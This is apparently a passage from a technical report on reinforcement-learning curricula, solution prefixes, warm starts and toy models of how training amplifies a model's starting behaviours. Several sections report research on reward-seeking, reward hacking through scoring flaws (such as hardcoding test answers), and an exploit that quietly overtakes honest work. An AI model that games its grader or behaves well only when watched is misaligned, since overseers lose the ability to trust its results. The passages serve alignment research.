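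The old goals may have lasted because, in these runs, the object from the first stage was absent in the second, so an agent that still preferred it lost no reward. Putting the old object into later mazes as a decoy would turn them into separating levels, because every step towards it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. A designer who starts with easy tasks could do the same with anything that only the easy tasks rewarded. Otherwise, an agent that masters the final task may still have goals from the first.

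### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

Replaying rare levels can also do harm. A second paper led by Jiang, *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), points out that a curriculum changes how often chance events happen in training. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is uncertainty about events that are random from the agent's point of view, such as whether a road that looks dry is icy. An agent learns the odds of such events from experience, so an agent trained on a curriculum can learn the wrong odds.

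Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork and can take a short road or a long one. The short road has a gate that the robot can't see from the fork. If the gate is open, the robot gets a reward of 1, and if it is shut, the robot runs out of time and gets 0. On the long road it always gets 0.7. In real use the gate is open 90% of the time, so the robot should always take the short road, for an average return of 0.9.

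A regret-based teacher will disturb this. When the robot always takes the short road, its regret is 0 with the gate open and 0.7 with the gate shut, so the teacher replays levels with a shut gate. Once more than 30% of the levels are like this, the short road earns less than 0.7 in training and the robot learns to take the long one. The teacher then has reason to replay open gates. At equilibrium, the gate is shut in 30% of training levels and the robot takes the short road 30% of the time. Its regret is 0.21 whether the gate is open or shut, which is the lowest worst case possible. In real use, it earns

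0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76.

The robot has become too cautious because shut gates were three times as common in training as they are in reality.

The simplest fix is to keep the gate at its true odds and let the curriculum change only other features, such as the layout of the roads. But Jiang and colleagues note that this prevents the curriculum from concentrating on difficult combinations of gate and layout. Their method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose any level and corrects what the agent learns from it. At each step, SAMPLR uses the true odds and everything the agent has observed to work out what the hidden state could be. It then draws a state from those possibilities, simulates the agent's action there and trains the agent on the result.

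In the example, whatever level the teacher chose, a robot that takes the short road would train on an open gate 90% of the time. Observations change the odds. Suppose a warning lamp is lit on 80% of the days when the gate is shut and 10% of the days when it is open. After seeing the lamp lit, the robot should believe that the gate is shut with probability

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 0.47.

The short road is then worth about 0.53, and SAMPLR would teach the robot to take the long road only on those days. Jiang and colleagues proved that the correction preserves the policy that is best under the true odds. SAMPLR requires the designer to know those odds and to have a simulator that can start from any hidden state, which rules out most physical robots.

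Changing the mixture of layouts is harmless in the cheese maze because the mouse can see where the cheese is. The best response to each layout stays the same however often the teacher moves the cheese. A designer can therefore let a curriculum change how often the agent encounters things it can see, but should be careful about changing the frequency of things it has to guess.

Demonstrations can also distort the odds. If the designer keeps only successful recordings and starts the agent from states along them, the gate will be open in every recording where the demonstrator took the short road. The agent may then learn that the short road always works, which is the opposite mistake.

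### Whether variety favours seeking reward itself

Training on varied levels removes proxy goals such as "go to the corner" because each proxy fails in some levels. One strategy that succeeds in every training level is to work out what earns reward and then do it. This requires reasoning about how one is scored, which a language model can do but a mouse in a gridworld can't.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Suppose a model realises it could pass a coding test by writing the expected answers into the program. If it refrains only because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well as long as it expects competent oversight. Meinke believes current models have fairly consistently become reward-seekers.

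Reward-seeking is a proxy, in the sense used for the cheese maze, that no training level can separate from the intended goal, because such a level would have to reward the agent for ignoring what earns reward. If the reward is correct on every level, a reward-seeker has zero regret on all of them, so minimax regret does not rule it out. It behaves differently from an agent with the intended goal only where it thinks that nobody is grading it, or that the grader is easy to fool.

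*Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, the agent either reasons about reward during a rollout or relies on skills specific to the environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. Training reinforces whichever approach currently earns more reward, and what the agent learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones.

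When training uses a single environment, reward-seeking prevails over specific skills if it starts out more effective or improves quickly enough to catch up. Adding environments strengthens both, but especially the one that carries over better from one environment to another. If reward-seeking is more effective on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it dominates once training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

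A simplified calculation shows why a fixed training budget could strengthen the effect. Suppose an agent has 10,000 rollouts and reasons about reward in 5% of them. If reasoning about reward carries over perfectly and specific skills don't carry over at all, then:

| Environments | Rollouts in each | Practice at reasoning about reward | Practice at each specific skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 950 |
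| 100 | 100 | 500 | 95 |

Each specific skill gets almost twice as much practice as reasoning about reward when there are ten training environments, but less than a fifth as much when there are a hundred.

The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. The essay describes several parts of its model as unrealistic, including the assumption that improving at a task directly doesn't help the agent when it reasons about reward. One reader objected that if reward-seeking is useful only when the agent already has the specific skill, it adds overhead without any benefit, so training shouldn't favour it. The reader also noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety may favour general abilities, but not necessarily reward-seeking.

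Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, replaces the toy model with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It similarly predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The framework has some experimental support, but this doesn't show that variety produces reward-seekers in practice.

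Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 by giving them conflicting beliefs about what their grader rewards and what their users want, and found that the model favoured what the grader rewards more as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training contributed to the different results.

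The possibility that varied training environments favour reward-seeking is no reason to avoid variety for an agent that can't represent its grader, such as a maze robot. For a language model, narrower training would be a doubtful remedy, because it would bring back the ordinary proxies, which experiments have shown do arise. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would first train a language model to reason about reward more often, then give copies of it reinforcement learning on different numbers of environments. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate in the copies trained on more environments.

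## Partial solutions and warm starts for language models

Developers train many language models on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. A solution may run to thousands of tokens, but the reward comes only at the end, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a hard problem, the model can therefore make many attempts without earning a reward.

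### Groups that teach nothing

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say 16. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If every answer fails, or every answer succeeds, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

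If each of g answers succeeds independently with probability p, the share of groups that give no gradient is

(1 − p)^g + p^g.

For p = 0.001 and g = 16, 98.4% of groups contain no success. Only about 1.6% are useful, so if the problem comes up once per pass through the training set, it produces a useful group about once every 63 passes on average. Larger groups don't reduce the average number of answers needed per success. Doubling the group to 32 answers raises the share with a success to 3.2%, and an even chance of at least one success requires 693 answers.

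Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a popular maths training set, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. They then collected problems on which the model had failed 128 times in a row. By the 3/n rule, its true success rate on such a problem could still be as high as 2.3%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on 256 of them did raise the average success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%. Rewarding the model for more varied writing made its output increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems.

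### Shortening the solution as the model improves

A more direct remedy is to show the model the beginning of a correct solution, called a *prefix*, and let it write the rest. This is the language-model version of starting an Atari agent partway through a recorded game.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called R3, in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They warm-started the model on demonstrations, then chose five or six starting points along each one, at line breaks where possible. At first they moved the start in stages from the end of the solution back to the beginning. Performance dropped sharply each time the stage changed, and the final result was only slightly better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. R3 therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training, much like the fixed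 mixture of starts that worked for Yin and colleagues' robot arms.

R3 doesn't adjust the prefixes to the model's success. AdaPrefix-GRPO, which Beliaev (2026) introduced in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, does. It tries to keep the success rate near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest:

1. Test the untrained model on 512 problems while showing it 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the solution. Start with the share at which it would succeed about half the time.
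2. Make four attempts at every training problem with this share, to estimate how hard each one is.
3. Train on groups of eight answers. Show up to 15 percentage points more of the solution for harder problems and up to 15 points less for easier ones.
4. Every 10 updates, compare the average success rate with 50% and change the share by at most 5 points.
5. During the last fifth of training, lower a cap on the share until it reaches zero.

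Step 4 draws a straight line through the last two measurements. Suppose the model succeeded 70% of the time when it saw 60% of each solution, and 62% of the time when it saw 55%. The line reaches a 50% success rate where the model sees 47.5% of each solution, but the limit on each change allows the share shown to drop only to 50%.

Beliaev tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on new hard maths problems without giving it prefixes. It solved 48.2% in one attempt, compared with 30.1% after ordinary GRPO and 36.2% after training with prefixes of fixed length. Most of the gain came from adjusting the length. Without step 5 the model still reached 44.8%, whereas withdrawing the fixed prefixes in a similar way raised their result only to 38.7%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 22 points over GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model gained 9.

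The methods used equal training compute, not counting steps 1 and 2. Those steps take about 37,000 attempts, compared with about 57,000 in the whole GRPO run. Because they involve no gradient updates, they would probably add no more than a sixth to the compute, which is too little to explain the gain.

The trained model's solutions were also much shorter, averaging 4,400 tokens compared with 7,900 after GRPO, although the reward did not favour brevity. Beliaev suspects that ordinary GRPO finds its rare successes through long, lucky searches and then reinforces that style, but has not tested this.

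### Prefixes of fixed length

PrefixRL, from Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, takes its prefixes from earlier attempts by the same model, so it needs no human or stronger model to write solutions:

1. Sample answers to each hard problem until one is correct.
2. Cut that answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length.
3. Train on the three prefixed versions and the original problem together.

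Step 1 takes a lot of computation, because a problem with a success rate of 0.001 needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one correct answer. Even counting these attempts, PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the original problems with about half the computation of the best alternative, a warm start on the same correct answers followed by reinforcement learning. Prefixes from a different family of models worked about as well.

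Setlur and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any policy that does best on the mixture also does best on the original problems. The main condition is that the model can represent a policy that writes all the correct solutions used for prefixes. Such a policy would solve the original problems and complete the prefixes, so the two aims don't conflict. The converse doesn't hold, because a model that solves every original problem but can't complete the prefixes does best on the original problems but not on the mixture. The prefixes can therefore favour some policies over others that do equally well on the original problems.

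In POPE, Qu and colleagues use human-written solutions. They try prefixes of several lengths and keep the shortest from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. The prefix goes into the prompt with an instruction to continue from it. Half of the hard problems in training come with a prefix and half without. The table shows how often the trained models solved the hard training problems on a single attempt, without a prefix.

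| Training problems | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

The prefixes helped most when the training set also contained easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute the low figures in the middle column to *ray interference*, in which a model's continued improvement on problems where it already earns reward slows its progress on others. Adding easier tasks is a standard curriculum, but here it nearly stopped the model from learning the hard ones. Easy problems did improve results on AIME 2025, a standard competition test, so a developer may still want to include them.

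### Hints that help find an answer

The methods so far train the model to continue a prefix that it won't have in use. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, use a partial solution only to find a correct answer, then train the model to give that answer without it:

1. Train for one pass through the problems without hints.
2. After each pass, reveal one more piece of the reference solution for every problem that the model failed, and hide one piece for every problem that it solved.
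3. On the next pass, sample some answers with the hint and some without.
4. Accept a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted one.
5. Train on the unhinted answers by reinforcement learning. Train on the accepted ones by imitation, as responses to the original problem.

Suppose the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and 30% of the time with one. Four attempts of each kind find at least one correct answer with probability

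1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

Eight attempts without a hint would find one only 0.8% of the time.

The check in step 4 matters when the hints contain errors. In a simulation, Phan and colleagues gave a model reference solutions that were always wrong about three of the eight difficult kinds of decision. Training directly on these solutions led to a success rate of 12.8% on new hard problems, and accepting hinted answers without the check did about as badly. The full method reached 99.5%, although it accepted only about seven hinted answers per run. The same few decisions came up in many problems, so a few correct examples were enough to start learning.

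However, the check depends only on the score. Once the hint includes the whole solution, a model can copy the final answer and pass step 4 even if its reasoning is poor. If the language-model experiments followed this schedule over their three passes, each piece was half of the solution, and the last pass showed the whole solution for any problem the model had failed twice.

The next table compares how the methods train on their help and withdraw it. The last column compares their results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning when the models are tested without help. The models and tests differ between methods, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

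| Method | Tokens that receive gradient | How the help ends | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | The model's continuation | It doesn't fade, but starts at all distances stay in the mix | 4.1 points higher on average over eight reasoning tasks |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | The model's continuation | Prefixes shrink as success rises, then a cap forces them to zero | 48.2% instead of 30.1% on new hard maths problems |
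| PrefixRL | The model's continuation | It doesn't fade, but a quarter of the training problems have no prefix | More than 10 points higher on three sets of competition problems |
| POPE | The model's continuation | It doesn't fade, but half of the hard problems have no prefix | 15.5% instead of 13.6% on hard training problems |
| Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization | All of each unhinted answer and each accepted hinted one | One piece of the hint disappears after each pass with a success | 26.8% instead of 19.7% on average over four maths tests |

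### How far the skill transfers

A language model uses the same weights for the start and end of a solution, and Setlur and colleagues found that this can be enough for practice with a prefix to help on problems without one. An agent that stored a separate action for each state would learn nothing about the start from practising the end. They trained a model only on prefixed problems and tested it with prefixes of every length. It improved first at lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, this took longer, but there was still some improvement after 800 updates.

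The model's methods with and without a prefix also changed together. On one problem, most of the prefixes mentioned a particular theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. The model gradually dropped that theorem for another that it had used less than 2% of the time, and it made the same change when it had no prefix. The prefix therefore didn't lock the model into one method, although other habits from demonstrations may last longer.

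Transfer seems to depend on the model going back over the early steps. When Qu and colleagues told one model not to repeat or rephrase any part of the prefix, it solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it than a model that was free to restate the prefix. A model that restates the early steps practises writing them, which it must do when the prefix is gone.

The content of the prefix also matters. Setlur and colleagues put one solved problem in the prompt and trained the model on another. When the two problems called for a similar strategy, the chance of solving the trained problem at least once in four attempts rose to 63%. The chance for the problem in the prompt, on which the model was never trained, rose to 60%. Training without the solved problem in the prompt gave only 18%. Adding an unrelated solved problem made no difference. These figures come from only three problems.

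Transfer fails most clearly when the help gives away the answer. Phan and colleagues trained a model that always saw the full solution. It soon earned high rewards with answers only a few tokens long, but did poorly without the solution. In their simulation, a model trained this way fell to chance performance when the solution was removed. This failure doesn't show up in training reward, so developers need to measure success without the solution throughout training.

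Help can also harm a model that doesn't need it. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on standard maths problems with correct prefixes from a weaker model. Their average scores over five tests were 36.6% and 39.6%, compared with 39.6% and 43.0% after GRPO without prefixes, possibly because the problems were already within reach and the prefixes removed steps that the models could have practised. Prefixes from *wrong* solutions worked better, with averages of 42.2% and 44.9%. These prefixes made the problems harder and taught the models to recover from mistakes.

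Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *When All Rollouts Fail*, that prefixes teach a model to continue from places it can't reach alone. In their tests, an earlier method called Prefix-RFT scored below GRPO on average with a 4-billion-parameter model (25.5% compared with 27.9%) and about the same with an 8-billion-parameter one. But it scored slightly above GRPO on interactive household and science tasks, and Beliaev found that a version of it outperformed GRPO on hard maths. According to Setlur and colleagues, Prefix-RFT also trains the model to imitate parts of expert solutions, so its results are weak evidence about methods that only show the model the prefix.

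Wang and colleagues' alternative applies only when every answer in a group is wrong. The learner and a teacher that has seen the solution each list likely next tokens. The program samples from the tokens on both lists, using the learner's probabilities. If the resulting answer is correct, it replaces one of the wrong ones. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 32.0% without putting the solution in its prompt.

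### When to stop a warm start

Unlike a prefix, a warm start trains the model to write the demonstrations itself. The developer has to choose which demonstrations to use and how long to train on them. Developers commonly save several checkpoints during this training and start reinforcement learning from the one with the highest score.

Aphale and Liu (2026) found in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that this can pick the worst checkpoint. They trained a 3-billion-parameter programming model on 5,000 problems with solutions written by a stronger model, saving checkpoints after one to almost six passes. They then ran GRPO from each checkpoint with groups of eight answers. The figures are averages over three runs.

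| Passes through the demonstrations | Entropy before GRPO | Success in one attempt before GRPO | Best success in ten attempts during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

*Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

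H = −Σ_v p_v ln p_v.

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain of the next token. A model that gives one token 95.6% and another 4.4% has an entropy of about 0.18 nats. Longer training on demonstrations tends to lower entropy, and a model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time. The answers sampled for a given problem then tend to all succeed or all fail, which can be hard to see from the average success rate. If a model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is 20%, but no group of answers gives any gradient.

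In one run from the last checkpoint, the success rate had fallen to 2% after 200 updates. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight give no gradient. This helps explain why the model recovered so little, but not why its success rate fell, since a group without a gradient can't make the model worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay contributed to the fall.

One proposed check measures entropy on 40 problems before reinforcement learning and flags the checkpoint if entropy is below 0.18. A second stops a run if entropy falls by more than half between updates 10 and 150, which saves 62.5% of that run's computing power.

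The exact thresholds look unreliable. In the run used to set them, the first check flagged the checkpoint that Aphale and Liu recommend, taken after 1.9 passes. Neither check flagged the one taken after 3.8 passes, which led to the second-worst result. Raising entropy artificially didn't help. A version trained to spread some probability over all tokens had the highest score before GRPO and the lowest during it.

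The problem also depends on the model. Every checkpoint led to a similar result with a 6.7-billion-parameter model that already solved 35% to 41% of the problems in one attempt. For both models, the checkpoint from 1.9 passes gave the best results on a longer test after GRPO. On that test, the smaller model was less likely to solve a problem in ten attempts after GRPO than before, whichever checkpoint it started from.

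A short trial may be a better guide than entropy for choosing a checkpoint. The ranking of the smaller model's checkpoints was already visible after 50 of the 400 updates, so a developer could run 50 updates from each of five checkpoints with less than two-thirds of the compute needed for one full run.

### Whose demonstrations, and whether to use any

The content of a warm start matters as well as its length. Qu and colleagues trained their model on complete human solutions to the hard problems, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. When they used only the beginning of each human solution and let the model write the rest, the score fell to 38.1%. They attribute the drops to the mismatch between concise human solutions and the model's own way of reasoning. With reinforcement learning after the warm start, the model solved virtually no more hard problems than with reinforcement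 learning alone.

Beliaev had better results with solutions written by another reasoning model. Training for one pass on about 6,800 of them before GRPO gave a success rate of 33.1%, compared with 30.1% without the warm start. The difference is within the margin of error, but the warm start showed no sign of harm.

Warm-starting a model on its own solutions can still make its outputs less varied. Setlur and colleagues warm-started a model on its own correct answers to 1,000 problems, one per problem. Its entropy fell sharply and kept falling during reinforcement learning. After about 100 updates, it also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts. They think avoiding this would require a much larger set of answers.

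Some models need no warm start. Xu and colleagues applied GRPO directly to two models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The models' average scores rose from 26.6% to 39.6% and from 29.3% to 43.0%. Phan and colleagues saw a smaller rise, from 16.1% to 19.7%, with an older 3-billion-parameter model. All of these models had already learned from some demonstrations, since pretraining text includes many worked solutions.

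A developer could start reinforcement learning even earlier, from a checkpoint saved partway through pretraining. Whether that checkpoint can learn depends on how often it already solves the problems. If it almost never does, it will first need easier problems or solution prefixes.

Whether a model needs a warm start can also depend on the answer format. Phan and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter model struggled to learn when its answers had to follow an elaborate template, and switched to a simpler one for their main experiments. If a model fails only because it can't produce the required format, changing the format may be easier than collecting demonstrations. A very short warm start may also be enough. Aphale and Liu used just 100 updates to teach the format before the rest of training.

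## Why reinforcement learning can keep behaviour the reward ignores

A warm start gives a model a mixture of approaches to a task, and some of them may earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning tends to favour whichever of these is more common at the start, as with the two routes in the small gridworld.

### How a small lead grows

The research group Geodesic published a toy model of this effect in July 2026 and credits the first proof to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

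Suppose a warm-started agent in the small gridworld reaches the goal over the wall in 6% of its rollouts and under the wall in 4%, and fails in the other 90%. Treat each route as a single action with a reward of 1, and failure as an action with a reward of 0. A *softmax* policy stores a number z_i, called a *logit*, for each action and chooses that action with probability

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

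Raising z_i by a small amount raises p_i in proportion to p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j in proportion to p_i p_j. The effect on the average reward r̄ = Σ p_j r_j is therefore p_i r_i − p_i r̄, and gradient ascent changes the logit at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄).

The term in brackets is the action's advantage. At the start r̄ is 0.1, so both routes have an advantage of 0.9. But the agent takes the upper route more often, so it reinforces that route more often. The upper route's logit grows at a rate of 0.054, and the lower route's at 0.036. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of p_over/p_under, so this ratio keeps rising as long as the agent sometimes fails.

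Two quantities stay constant during training, and together they give the exact split. One is the sum of all the logits, because the rates p_i(r_i − r̄) add up to r̄ − r̄ = 0. To find the other, let v_i = e^(−z_i) and Z = Σ_j e^(z_j). Since v_i p_i = 1/Z,

dv_i/dt = −(r_i − r̄)/Z.

The two routes have the same reward, so their v's fall at the same rate and the difference between them never changes.

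Adding a constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so we can start with z_i = ln p_i. Then v_over = 1/0.06 = 16.67 and v_under = 1/0.04 = 25, a difference of 8.33. The product of all three v's is 1/(0.06 × 0.04 × 0.90) ≈ 463, and it stays there because the sum of the logits does. Writing x for v_over and s for the success rate, we get

s/(1 − s) = 463 (2x + 8.33) / [x(x + 8.33)]².

At 99% success, the left side is 99, so x ≈ 0.747. The upper route is then (0.747 + 8.33)/0.747 ≈ 12 times as likely as the lower one.

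| Success rate | Over the wall | Under the wall | Split among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 60/40 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 69/31 |
| 90% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 82/18 |
| 99% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 92/8 |
| 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 97/3 |

The lower route becomes more common at first because both routes replace failed attempts. It later declines, although it still earns the full reward every time.

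Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the ratio always rises but left open whether the rarer route eventually disappears. The sum of the logits is constant, so as failure dies out and its logit falls without limit, at least one route's logit must rise without limit. The lower route's logit can't, because v_under never drops below 8.33. With unlimited training, the split therefore approaches 100/0.

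A small bias in the warm start matters more when success is still rare, because the split moves further when reinforcement learning has to raise the success rate more. If the agent starts with the same 60/40 split but already succeeds 90% of the time, the split is only about 70/30 by the time its success rate reaches 99%.

Luck also matters more in that case. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and in this example the first success uses the lower route 40% of the time. When it does, the lower route becomes more likely, and its lead can then grow in the same way. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely and equally rewarded actions ended with quite different preferences. The differences were larger with smaller batches and larger updates.

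### What a penalty or an entropy bonus changes

A penalty for leaving a reference policy gives a different result. Suppose the agent maximises

r̄ − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the warm-started policy and β is the weight on the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

p_i ∝ p_i^ref e^(r_i/β).

Both routes have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the split stays at 60/40. With β = 0.147, the best policy succeeds 99% of the time, going over the wall in 59.4% of rollouts and under it in 39.6%. The best policy also keeps the 60/40 split if the penalty uses the KL divergence in the other direction, as the penalty for the video-trained Minecraft agent did.

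This describes the best policy, which a training run may not reach. At the start, the agent matches the reference exactly, so the penalty has no gradient and the first updates still favour the more common route. The penalty pulls the split back only after the split has drifted. If the penalty's weight falls to zero during training, as it often does, nothing restores the split after that.

Another common addition is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for choosing actions more evenly. The best policy under a bonus with weight α is

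p_i ∝ e^(r_i/α).

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this result, in which an action's log-probability rises in proportion to its value. The formula doesn't include the warm start, so the best policy splits its successes 50/50. But the bonus makes actions equally likely rather than habits, so if three equally good routes go over the wall and one goes under, the agent goes over in 75% of its successes.

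| Training | Split among successes at 99% |
|---|---|
| Reward only, ordinary gradient | 92/8 |
| Reward only, natural gradient | 60/40 |
| Reference penalty, best policy | 60/40 |
| Entropy bonus, best policy | 50/50 |

The *natural gradient* in the second row measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its logits. Barzdukas and colleagues note that each logit then grows at a rate equal to its action's reward, so the ratio of the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions stays constant throughout training. The rich-get-richer effect therefore comes from the update rule as well as the reward.

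### When an exploit pays more

The starting mixture also matters when one approach earns more reward than another, but its influence may be temporary. Geodesic considers a model that can attempt a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, so they earn an average reward of 0.8, while the exploit always earns 1.

Suppose the model starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% exploits and 90% failures. The average reward is 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.082. The logit for honest attempts grows at 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082) ≈ 0.065, and the logit for the exploit at 0.01 × (1 − 0.082) ≈ 0.009. The honest logit grows about seven times as fast because the model samples honest attempts nine times as often.

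As honest attempts replace failures, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the honest approach loses its advantage while the exploit keeps one of about 0.2. Solving the equations for this example shows the exploit's share falling to about 0.3% before it recovers. The exploit overtakes the honest approach only after more than 100 times as much training as the honest approach needed to reach 80% of attempts. For most of that period, the reward is nearly flat and the model appears to have settled on honest work. If the two approaches had started at 5% each, the exploit would have led from the first update.

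A reference penalty limits the exploit but doesn't eliminate it. With the same β = 0.147, the best policy uses the exploit in about 29% of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting mixtures led to honest work under the exact gradient, but when attempts were sampled, a lucky exploit early in training sometimes led the model to learn the exploit instead.

The same equations apply to the reasons behind a behaviour. If trying to help the user and reward-seeking succeed equally often in training, the more common of the two becomes more common still. Geodesic simulated three such models that differed only in the starting balance between the two. Their success rates were identical throughout training, but the models behaved differently in new situations where trying to help and reward-seeking led to different actions.

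### What the model leaves out

Geodesic says plainly that these toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models. Several simplifications could change the result:

- **Each approach has its own logit.** In a neural network, approaches share weights, so an update that reinforces one can strengthen or weaken another.
- **The approaches never change.** A real model can get better at an approach with practice, or combine two of them.
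- **There is only one task.** An approach that makes no difference on one task may help or hurt on the next.
- **The updates follow the ordinary gradient.** Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that takes smaller steps in parameters whose gradients have been large. If each approach really had its own logit, this would cancel much of the more common one's lead.

Real training also stops after a limited number of updates, while the guarantees about which approach eventually wins assume unlimited training. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

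### Models with a known starting mixture

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the growth rule on a language model. It treats each behaviour as either present in a response or absent. If p is the share of responses that contain the behaviour and L = ln[p/(1 − p)], then

dL/dt ≈ 2kg p(1 − p),

where k is a constant of the training set-up and g is how much more reward the behaviour earns, in standard deviations. Using both p and g gave more accurate predictions than using the behaviour's frequency after the warm start alone, even though the value of k came from a single run. The frequency of a behaviour could still change dramatically during reinforcement learning, so the warm start doesn't fix it. Because the rule depends on g, this is better evidence that behaviours grow in proportion to probability and advantage than that a habit with no reward advantage will spread.

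To control the starting mixture, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After this warm start, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

They then rewarded correct answers to the questions labelled A. The model began almost every reply as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to 0%. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model still had the knowledge needed to answer them. Training had made all of Alice's behaviour more common, including her refusals.

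In another version, the two patterns were marked by the language of the model's reasoning instead of by names. The model answered questions labelled B correctly when it reasoned in Chinese, and questions labelled A correctly when it reasoned in English. The reward depended only on the final answer, and training weakly penalised moving away from the warm-started policy. Reinforcement learning on the B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on the *A* questions from 40% to 95%. Chinese reasoning spread because it accompanied the behaviour that earned more reward.

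A third experiment comes closer to testing the toy model's prediction about equally rewarded approaches, which these results don't address. Each question came with a year, and three characters refused questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the warm-start data, respectively. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on questions from 2025, which the characters with the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both answer, so those two should earn the same reward.

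The 2025 character outnumbered the 2026 one 75 to 25 in the data. After training, it produced 81% of all replies, and therefore at least 81% of the replies from those two characters. This shift is in the direction the theory predicts, but it may be smaller than predicted, since the toy model gives a split of about 97/3 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. If the 2026 character produced most of the other replies, its share had hardly fallen. The 2026 character certainly survived, because a second round of training on questions from 2026 raised its share to 96%.

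### Warm starts with similar scores and different habits

Two chess models provide a less artificial example. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) gave copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model different warm starts. One trained the model to give the best move immediately. The other trained it to give a sequence of four to six good moves by the two sides, followed by an estimate of how much the position would change. In the larger runs, both warm starts also included smaller amounts of other chess data.

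Both models then went through reinforcement learning on four chess tasks, such as choosing the best of five moves, and reached similar final scores. But the model first trained on single moves learned to write reasoning that often had little to do with the move it chose, while the one first trained on sequences largely kept its reasoning and moves consistent. A separate language model judged this consistency, which did not affect the reward.

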